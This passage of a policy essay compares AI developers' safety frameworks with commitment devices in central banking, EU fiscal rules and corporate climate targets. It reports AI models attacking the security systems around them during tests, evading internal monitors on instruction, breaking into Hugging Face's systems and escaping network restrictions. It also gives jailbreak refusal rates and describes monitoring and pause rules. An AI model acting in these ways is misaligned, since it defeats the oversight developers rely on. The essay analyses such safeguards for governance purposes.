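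OpenAI also missed an update it had expected to make. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework eleven days after it could no longer rule out a Critical model. When it confirmed the designation in September, it used the April 2025 definition almost word for word. The framework described the update as an expectation, so OpenAI did not break a promise, but the update would have been the natural time to settle what a Critical standard was.

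### The decision to release

OpenAI released Astra to its first users on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It justified the release by arguing that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. This is an outcome standard, and OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the company has met it, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee.

Some of the published evidence is strong. OpenAI adapted some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In another evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts that asked for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor.

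The framework doesn't say whether 91.5% is enough. If attempts were independent, someone who made eight of this kind would have about a 51% chance of getting past the model at least once (1 − 0.915⁸). Real attackers would also face separate filters, account checks and monitors, so this figure doesn't measure their chance of success. Deciding whether a high refusal rate is enough therefore requires a judgement about those other protections.

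The evidence on monitoring was less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed the model to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Under the framework, if OpenAI finds that a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards has to hold up despite that ability. OpenAI answered that the findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that the model was otherwise better behaved. The clause required OpenAI to have an answer but let it judge for itself whether that answer was good enough.

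OpenAI did not rely on its escape clause, which has more conditions than the one in version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

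OpenAI changed its tests for biological risks while it assessed Astra, but outsiders could follow the change. It retired two of its three tests for the Critical level. In one of those two, models had worked out from the name of a setting that only one answer was correct. OpenAI added three new tests, setting their pass marks with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and reported the results of the retired tests one last time. Astra scored 0% on the retired test with a pass mark of 30%, and about 11% on the one with a pass mark of 90%. It also fell short on all four tests in the new set, which were the remaining old test and the three new ones. Readers could therefore see that Astra would have stayed below the Critical level even if OpenAI had kept the old tests.

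OpenAI treated the pass marks for the High level as evidence, but not as conclusive. Astra exceeded three of the four after OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating it. On one of the three, this adjustment raised its score from 63% to 90%, above the pass mark of 80%. OpenAI treated the model as High but acknowledged that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. A precise rule about how to count refusals had more effect here than the pass mark alone would have had.

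### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had begun to slow down before it warned about Astra. In July, agents built on another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking the ExploitGym test. The table lists the pauses that followed and any written requirement OpenAI cited for each. Several pauses involved reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

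| Period | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | Requirement it cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Research runs in which top models could execute code or use tools with internet access | To secure its research systems | None |
| Two weeks in the summer | RL training of the latest models intended for release | To strengthen and test its research systems and extend monitoring | None |
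| From 7 August | Work on Astra that missed the new security controls | Astra might be Critical | The framework's demand for safeguards during development |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | To gather evidence of alignment and meet new security requirements | None |
| 11 days from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had got past its network restrictions | Its "safety standards" |
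| Autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time | Its "safety standards" |

The framework clearly led OpenAI to pause work on Astra. It requires additional safeguards for models that have reached or "are forecasted to reach" the Critical level, so OpenAI did not need to be certain that Astra had reached it. In the system card, the company links that requirement to its decision to pause workloads until they complied. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the slowdown as required by the framework. But OpenAI decided which controls were necessary, and therefore how much work had to stop.

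The other pauses appear to have been discretionary. OpenAI explained the two-week pause by saying that its standards had to stay ahead of the risks and that it "wanted to take the time necessary to meet those standards". *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) attributes the company's pauses and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to the same kind of standards, and does not cite a clause that would have forbidden it to continue. The 11-day figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that post. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop research models within 35 seconds of an order, which makes it easier to obey a rule about when to stop but does not set one.

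Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining until January 2027 also looks discretionary. Amodei attributed it to the need for better security and alignment standards, not to either of the two situations in which Anthropic promises a delay under version 3.4 of its RSP.

These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work when no exact promise requires it, but not that it would do so without an embarrassing incident. An exact commitment is supposed to work before anything has gone wrong, whereas OpenAI paused after a break-in at another company, a possible Critical model and an escape from its own network, while the public was watching closely.

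The July incident supports precise wording more strongly than the pauses count against it. OpenAI had already warned in its April 2025 framework that a model with strong cyber abilities might get around sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring, and so undermine the company's control over every other risk. At the High level, the framework required safeguards against misaligned models for "large-scale internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this covered an evaluation like ExploitGym. Fifteen months later, the company's monitoring still left out some training and research runs in which models used tools.

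Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the break-in. A short rule requiring the same or equally strong safeguards in research would therefore probably have helped. OpenAI could have written this rule without forecasting a model's abilities and complied with it without inventing a new protection. The company had foreseen the danger in general terms and had a suitable safeguard, but no clause required it to use that safeguard against that danger.

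After the incident, OpenAI wrote rules far more exact than the framework. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in RL training or evaluation. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Doubt therefore favours stopping, as it did in Anthropic's rule for inconclusive tests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

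Defenders of flexibility can point out that OpenAI wrote these rules after learning what had gone wrong, which is when they expect exact rules to be most useful. But the rules appeared in a blog post about current practice. OpenAI said it would combine its new safeguards in a revised framework. Until it does, it can drop the 30-minute rule without changing the framework.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the August slowdown as "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. Anthropic maintained that its commitment to safety had not changed. SaferAI's researchers had rated its framework highest of twelve in their 2025 study, but OpenAI was the first to announce a major slowdown that summer. That doesn't make the rating wrong, because although Anthropic had also found that its models had broken into real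 systems during tests, OpenAI was dealing with a possible Critical model as well.

### Why the ratings cannot settle the question

If exact wording constrains companies, those with exact frameworks should also score well on conduct. Published ratings could provide a more systematic test of this, but most of the available scores measure something other than conduct.

Stelling and colleagues scored the texts of the frameworks and gave credit for terms that outsiders can verify. A company that adds a number to its threshold can therefore raise its score without changing anything it does. The scores compare the twelve documents with good practice in risk management. They do not measure behaviour separately, so they cannot show whether companies with higher-scoring documents behave better.

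The Future of Life Institute's index covers developers more broadly, but its reviewers also gave companies lower grades where quantitative thresholds were missing. To that extent, companies with more exact wording score higher because of the wording itself. An evaluator could avoid this by having one group grade the wording of each clause and a second group, who had not seen those grades, check what the company did. The second group would need internal records that companies rarely release.

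With only twelve companies, the correlation between precise wording and good conduct would have to exceed about 0.58, a strong relationship, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The leading developers also have larger safety teams, more dangerous models and more journalists watching them, and any of these could affect both the wording of their commitments and their conduct. A company whose models never come near a threshold can also keep all its promises about dangerous models without doing anything.

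In perhaps five clear cases, a threshold led a company to act or make a declaration. Anthropic turned on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and declared its automated research threshold met in November 2026. OpenAI prepared for the High level in biology in June 2025, first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and reached the Critical level with Astra that summer. All five cases involve these two companies, and most of what outsiders know about the cases comes from the companies themselves.

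Comparing Anthropic's conduct under different versions of its RSP doesn't settle the question either. Version 1.0, from 2023, was more exact than version 2.0, but no model required ASL-3 safeguards while version 1.0 was in force. The company's lapses in that period concerned tests, whereas its largest effort under version 2.0 concerned safeguards. Nobody knows whether it would have built better filters, or built them sooner, under version 1.0.

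Comparing clauses within one framework removes some of these difficulties, because the company, the model and the public attention are the same. In August 2026, OpenAI acted within a day on a trigger that contained no figures. The framework's most strongly worded clause required it to halt, but outsiders cannot tell whether that clause stopped any work that would otherwise have continued.

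## How other fields have combined firm promises with room to revise

AI developers have acted on a threshold too rarely to show whether a promise can bind a company for years and survive its authors' first mistake. Central banks, finance ministries and companies with climate targets have dealt with this problem for longer, and economists have analysed two designs that combine some firmness with some flexibility.

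### A fixed minimum with freedom above it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analyse a saver who knows that they will be tempted to spend too much and that they will learn something nobody else can verify, such as how badly they need money this year. Locking away a fixed sum protects them from the temptation but leaves them unable to respond to the need, while if they keep every option open they can respond but will overspend. They have to decide beforehand which options to rule out.

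The saver divides their wealth between spending now, *c*, and savings, *k*. In advance, they value the outcome at θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* measure the satisfaction from spending now and later, and θ is the strength of the need to spend now. When the time comes to choose, they instead maximise θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*), where β is between 0 and 1 and represents temptation. If β is 0.8, the saver gives the future only 80% of the weight they had planned.

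A tempted saver with need θ therefore makes the same choice as an untempted one with the larger need θ/β. Suppose needs range from 0.5 to 1.5 and β is 0.8. Someone with a need of 1.1 acts like an untempted person with a need of about 1.4, which is within the range. Someone with a need of 1.3 acts like an untempted person with a need of about 1.6, which is above the range, so they are certainly overspending. Freedom to choose has no value for people whose needs are this high, and a minimum level of saving removes it. The best minimum also binds some people with slightly smaller needs, because preventing their overspending is worth more than the flexibility they lose.

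For example, suppose all needs between 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, and each doubling of a sum brings the same extra satisfaction. With £100, the saver would plan to spend £33 at the lowest need, £50 at a need of 1 and £60 at the highest. On the day, they would spend £38, £56 and £65 instead. The best rule is to save at least £44, which limits the saver's spending whenever their need is above 1. They then spend £56, the amount they would have planned for a need of 1.25, the average of the needs above 1. Compared with never giving in to temptation, the loss of satisfaction under this rule is about a third of the loss from fixing savings at £50, and about 60% of the loss from complete freedom.

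Stronger temptation calls for a higher minimum and leaves fewer people free to choose:

| Weight on the future when tempted (β) | Best minimum saving out of £100 | Share of cases in which the saver chooses freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | £42 | 73% |
| 0.8 | £44 | 50% |
| 0.6 | £48 | 14% |
| 0.5 | £50 | None |

Amador and colleagues prove that the best plan includes a minimum savings requirement whenever needs have an upper limit. If needs have no upper limit, complete freedom may be best. A minimum alone is the best plan only if larger needs do not become rarer too abruptly. With β at 0.8, a need that is 1% larger can be at most about 6% less common. Otherwise a more complicated plan does better, and it may include options that waste some of the saver's money so that people with small needs have no reason to claim larger ones.

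A company that writes a safety framework is in the saver's position if it expects to be tempted later, when it has a finished model to sell. The result then favours a minimum level of safeguards with discretion above it, like the misuse protections that Anthropic has promised not to weaken, and a stricter minimum for a company under heavier commercial pressure. But the saver cannot undo the plan, perhaps because the money is in a locked account, whereas Anthropic's board can change the RSP at any time. And the case for a minimum is weaker if a company believes an emergency of any size could justify an exception, because its needs then have no upper limit.

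The minimum is also only a substitute for having an outsider verify the saver's need. Amador and colleagues point out that if that were possible, the saver could write the need into a contract and avoid the temptation altogether.

### An override at a known cost

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) concerns a government tempted to let inflation rise to increase output for a while. Workers and firms foresee this and set higher wages and prices, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. The government can lower average inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but this banker responds too weakly to economic disruptions.

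Lohmann proposes that the government keep the power to dismiss the central banker, but face a penalty for using it. In ordinary times the penalty deters the government, so the banker can keep inflation low. In an extreme crisis, the banker knows that the government would accept the penalty, and so gives way. Policy becomes more flexible when flexibility matters most, without a dismissal.

Suppose that overriding the banker is worth 2 to the government in an ordinary year and 12 in a crisis. If the penalty for an override is 5, the banker has to take the threat seriously only in a crisis. If it is 1, the government can dictate policy every year, which amounts to full discretion. If it is 20, the government never can, and the banker's policy is as rigid as a fixed rule. The designers don't have to predict what the crisis will be. They only have to set the penalty above what an override is worth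 in an ordinary year and below what it is worth in a crisis, which here means between 2 and 12.

An AI company's board can override its framework too, but the main deterrent is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to estimate, as Karnofsky found with the first RSP. Requiring a 90-day wait or a vote by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a more predictable deterrent.

An escape clause can also help cause the situation it is meant for. If people expect a government to devalue its currency in bad times, investors demand higher interest rates and workers demand higher wages. The resulting strain makes devaluation more attractive, and the country may end up worse off than if it could never devalue. Anthropic's 2024 escape clause carried a similar risk. A rival that expected Anthropic to respond to carelessness by lowering its own safeguards had less to gain from being careful, and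 if the rival became less careful, Anthropic could use the clause.

### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

On 7 August 2013, the Bank of England announced that it did not intend to raise its main interest rate, Bank Rate, from 0.5% until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* estimated that reaching the threshold would take about 750,000 more jobs.

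A central bank can promise to keep interest rates low for an unspecified period, until a set date, or until the economy meets a set condition. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) reviewed other countries' experience with all three, and the Bank chose a condition. Carney (2013), then the Bank's governor, wrote to the Chancellor that explicit guidance would make very low interest rates more effective, partly by clarifying the Bank's intentions.

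The promise came with three exceptions, called "knockouts". According to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013), the first would apply if the committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least 0.5 percentage points above the 2% target. The second concerned the public's expectations of inflation. The third concerned financial stability, and a different committee at the Bank would decide whether it applied.

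The consequences were mild. The Bank of England would not automatically raise rates when unemployment reached 7%, and its news release, *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013), ruled out any presumption of an immediate rise if a knockout applied. Outsiders could also follow the conditions closely, because the Office for National Statistics published the unemployment rate every month and the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, compared the conditions with its own forecast in *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013).

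Unemployment fell much faster than the Bank had expected, partly because weak productivity meant firms needed more workers to produce the same output. By November, almost all respondents to a Reuters survey expected the Bank to lower its unemployment forecast, as the Bank of England (2013) recorded in that month's minutes. On 12 February 2014, when the latest unemployment rate was 7.1%, the Bank replaced the threshold with more general guidance. It said the economy still had spare capacity to use up before rates needed to rise, and that any rises would be gradual. Unemployment averaged 6.9% in the three months to February, more than two years earlier than the Bank's August forecast had implied.

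The Bank of England's 7% unemployment threshold failed because it was set too high. The Bank had expected 7% to be a useful point at which to reconsider interest rates, but it didn't raise them until November 2017, when unemployment was about 4.3%. It never broke its promise, and the promise had not become hard to keep. If it had promised to raise rates at 7%, it would have had to choose between breaking its word and raising them years too early.

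By contrast, Anthropic's 2023 threshold for autonomous replication could have halted training, so the company had more to gain from changing it than the Bank did from changing its own, and outsiders had more reason to be suspicious. The Bank also dropped its threshold just before it would have applied, but anyone could see the forecasting error in the public figures.

The Bank's disclaimers worked less well than its exceptions. Business Insider's *LIVE* (2013) reproduced a letter in which Carney warned that it would be wrong to think of 7% as a target. Most respondents to the Reuters survey still expected the first rate rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7%. The new guidance avoided this misunderstanding but was harder to check, because the Bank itself estimated spare capacity, at 1 to 1.5% of national output, whereas an independent agency had measured unemployment.

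### The European Union's 3% limit

A protocol to the Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, limited a government's yearly deficit to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) and its debt to 60%. The two limits are consistent if GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, because a constant deficit of 3% then leads to debt of about 60% of GDP (3 ÷ 5). With growth of 3%, the same deficit leads to debt of about 100%.

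Amador and colleagues apply their savings model to governments that value public spending more than their citizens do. The best constitution always includes a cap on spending, and the cap alone is enough under the same condition as before. The cap leaves a government free to respond to moderate needs, which matters because a constitution can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock, as Halac and Yared note in their work on fiscal rules.

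The European treaty has always let a government run a deficit above 3% of GDP if the excess is exceptional and temporary and the deficit stays close to the limit. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 made "exceptional" more exact by generally including any recession in which GDP fell by at least 2% in a year. A eurozone country that persistently failed to correct its deficit could be fined up to 0.5% of GDP.

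The first serious test came in 2003, when Germany and France were both over the limit. The European Commission wanted to move closer to sanctions, but on 25 November the finance ministers suspended the procedure. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in July 2004 but did not require the ministers to adopt the Commission's recommendations. The governments relaxed the rules in 2005 and have revised them several times since.

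| Year | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Any fall in GDP, or a long period of very weak growth, can count as exceptional. | Looser |
| 2011 | A fine on a eurozone country takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it. | Tighter |
| 2020 | A general escape clause relaxes the requirements until the end of 2023. | Looser for a time |
| 2024 | Countries over the deficit or debt limit agree on a spending path lasting four to seven years. | Mixed |
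| 2025 | Fifteen countries receive permission to spend up to 1.5% of GDP a year more on defence. | Looser for a time |

Governments changed the exceptions and penalties but kept the 3% figure throughout. The figure suits some countries and years better than others, but governments relaxed the rules mainly because complying had become costly, first for two of the largest members and later, during the pandemic, for nearly all of them.

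The EU's checks on national accounts also failed at least once. In 2009, Greece raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% to 12.5% of GDP within a few months. The EU then gave its statistical office stronger powers to examine member states' accounts.

The tougher rule on fines did not solve the enforcement problem. In 2016, after ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, the Commission recommended fines of zero and the ministers agreed. Finance ministers who vote for a fine know that their own country may be next. The limit still has some effect, since the EU opened procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy, in July 2024. But it works better as a public test of which governments have exceeded it than as a guarantee that they will be fined.

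### Corporate emissions targets for 2020

Corporate climate targets are closer to AI safety frameworks, because companies usually set them voluntarily and can change them without anyone's approval. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracked 1,041 companies that had promised to reduce emissions by 2020. The promises were precise, with a percentage, a starting year and an end year, and the average target was a cut of about 24%.

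| Outcome by the companies' own reports | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared without a reported outcome | 320 | 30.7% |

Finnair's target was among those that disappeared. When 2020 arrived, the airline did not mention it in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set new goals of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

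Some companies dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one. But Jiang and colleagues used reported emissions to calculate results for some of the 320 companies whose targets had disappeared, and 63.2% of those would have missed their targets. If that share held for all 320, the companies that missed their targets would make up 28% of the total, or about 290 companies, including the 8.5% that reported missing them.

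Little evidence suggests that the companies' targets were wrong in the way the Bank of England's number was. Companies with more demanding targets were no more likely to report a miss, and only 15% of the targets that disappeared did so in 2020, so the pandemic explains few of the disappearances. Cost probably mattered more, since targets disappeared more often in high-emission industries. In the energy sector, only two companies reported a miss, while about 39% of targets disappeared.

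Companies could drop their targets so easily mainly because almost nobody checked. The media reported on only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and all three had admitted it themselves. Jiang and colleagues found 78 sustainability reports from these companies, and only 26 acknowledged the failure. They found no significant reaction from shareholders, environmental rating agencies or the press. Yet companies' press coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced their targets.

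In the earlier signalling example, an insincere company avoids an exact promise only if outsiders discover more than half of all breaches. Here the press reported about 3% of the admitted misses and none of the disappearances, so an exact target was little evidence that a company was sincere.

Investors may even have punished companies for being honest. FedEx and Kraft Heinz both acknowledged missing their targets, and their shares lost about 4% and 6% relative to what the market would have predicted around the time of the news reports. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but others could reasonably conclude that saying nothing was safer.

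Disclosure laws did not obviously help. Targets disappeared at about 34% of companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find dropping a target less damaging than missing it, although claims of success may also be less reliable in countries without such laws. They recommend requiring companies to report progress on every announced target and having monitoring institutions pay particular attention to targets that disappear.

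AI safety frameworks currently get more attention than this. There are only about a dozen, and critics noticed when Anthropic had not defined ASL-4. It would be harder to watch them this closely if hundreds of companies had frameworks.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Bank of England tied its promise to the unemployment rate, which statisticians outside the Bank could measure to within a few tenths of a percentage point. Its critics could therefore agree that its forecast had been wrong. AI developers usually design and run their own tests, and experts disagree about what the results mean. If unemployment figures were as uncertain as METR's estimate of the speed-up in AI progress (about 2 times, but plausibly 1.3 to 3), a reported rate of 7% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 4.6% to 10.5%.

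The Bank knew the unemployment rate but misjudged what 7% would imply for interest rates. AI developers may similarly misjudge how much danger a model's ability creates, and they may also misjudge what the model can do.

AI developers also have fewer chances than central banks to correct their mistakes. A central bank decides on interest rates again within weeks and can reverse a bad decision, even if some of the damage remains. A developer cannot recall a stolen model or undo a pandemic. By Kaplow's reasoning, a central bank also has more reason to work out a rule because it makes such decisions often. The Bank's threshold was harmless because it was reached too early and only called for a review. A threshold for dangerous abilities could be disastrous if it is reached too late, whatever response it requires.

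Climate targets fail more gradually than AI safety commitments. A company that misses one can emit less later, and tonnes of carbon dioxide are easier to count than the ways a model might help an attacker. If almost a third of climate targets could still disappear, AI companies' promises about abilities that are harder to measure need at least as much outside attention.

The formal results also rest on assumptions that fit AI poorly. Amador and colleagues extend their result to several periods, but only if the need in one period is unrelated to the need in the next. An AI company's reasons for relaxing a safeguard, such as a rival's lead or a shortage of staff, tend to persist. Neither the savings model nor Lohmann's includes a rival who gains when the promise is kept, and Anthropic's main worry about pausing alone was that a rival would gain.
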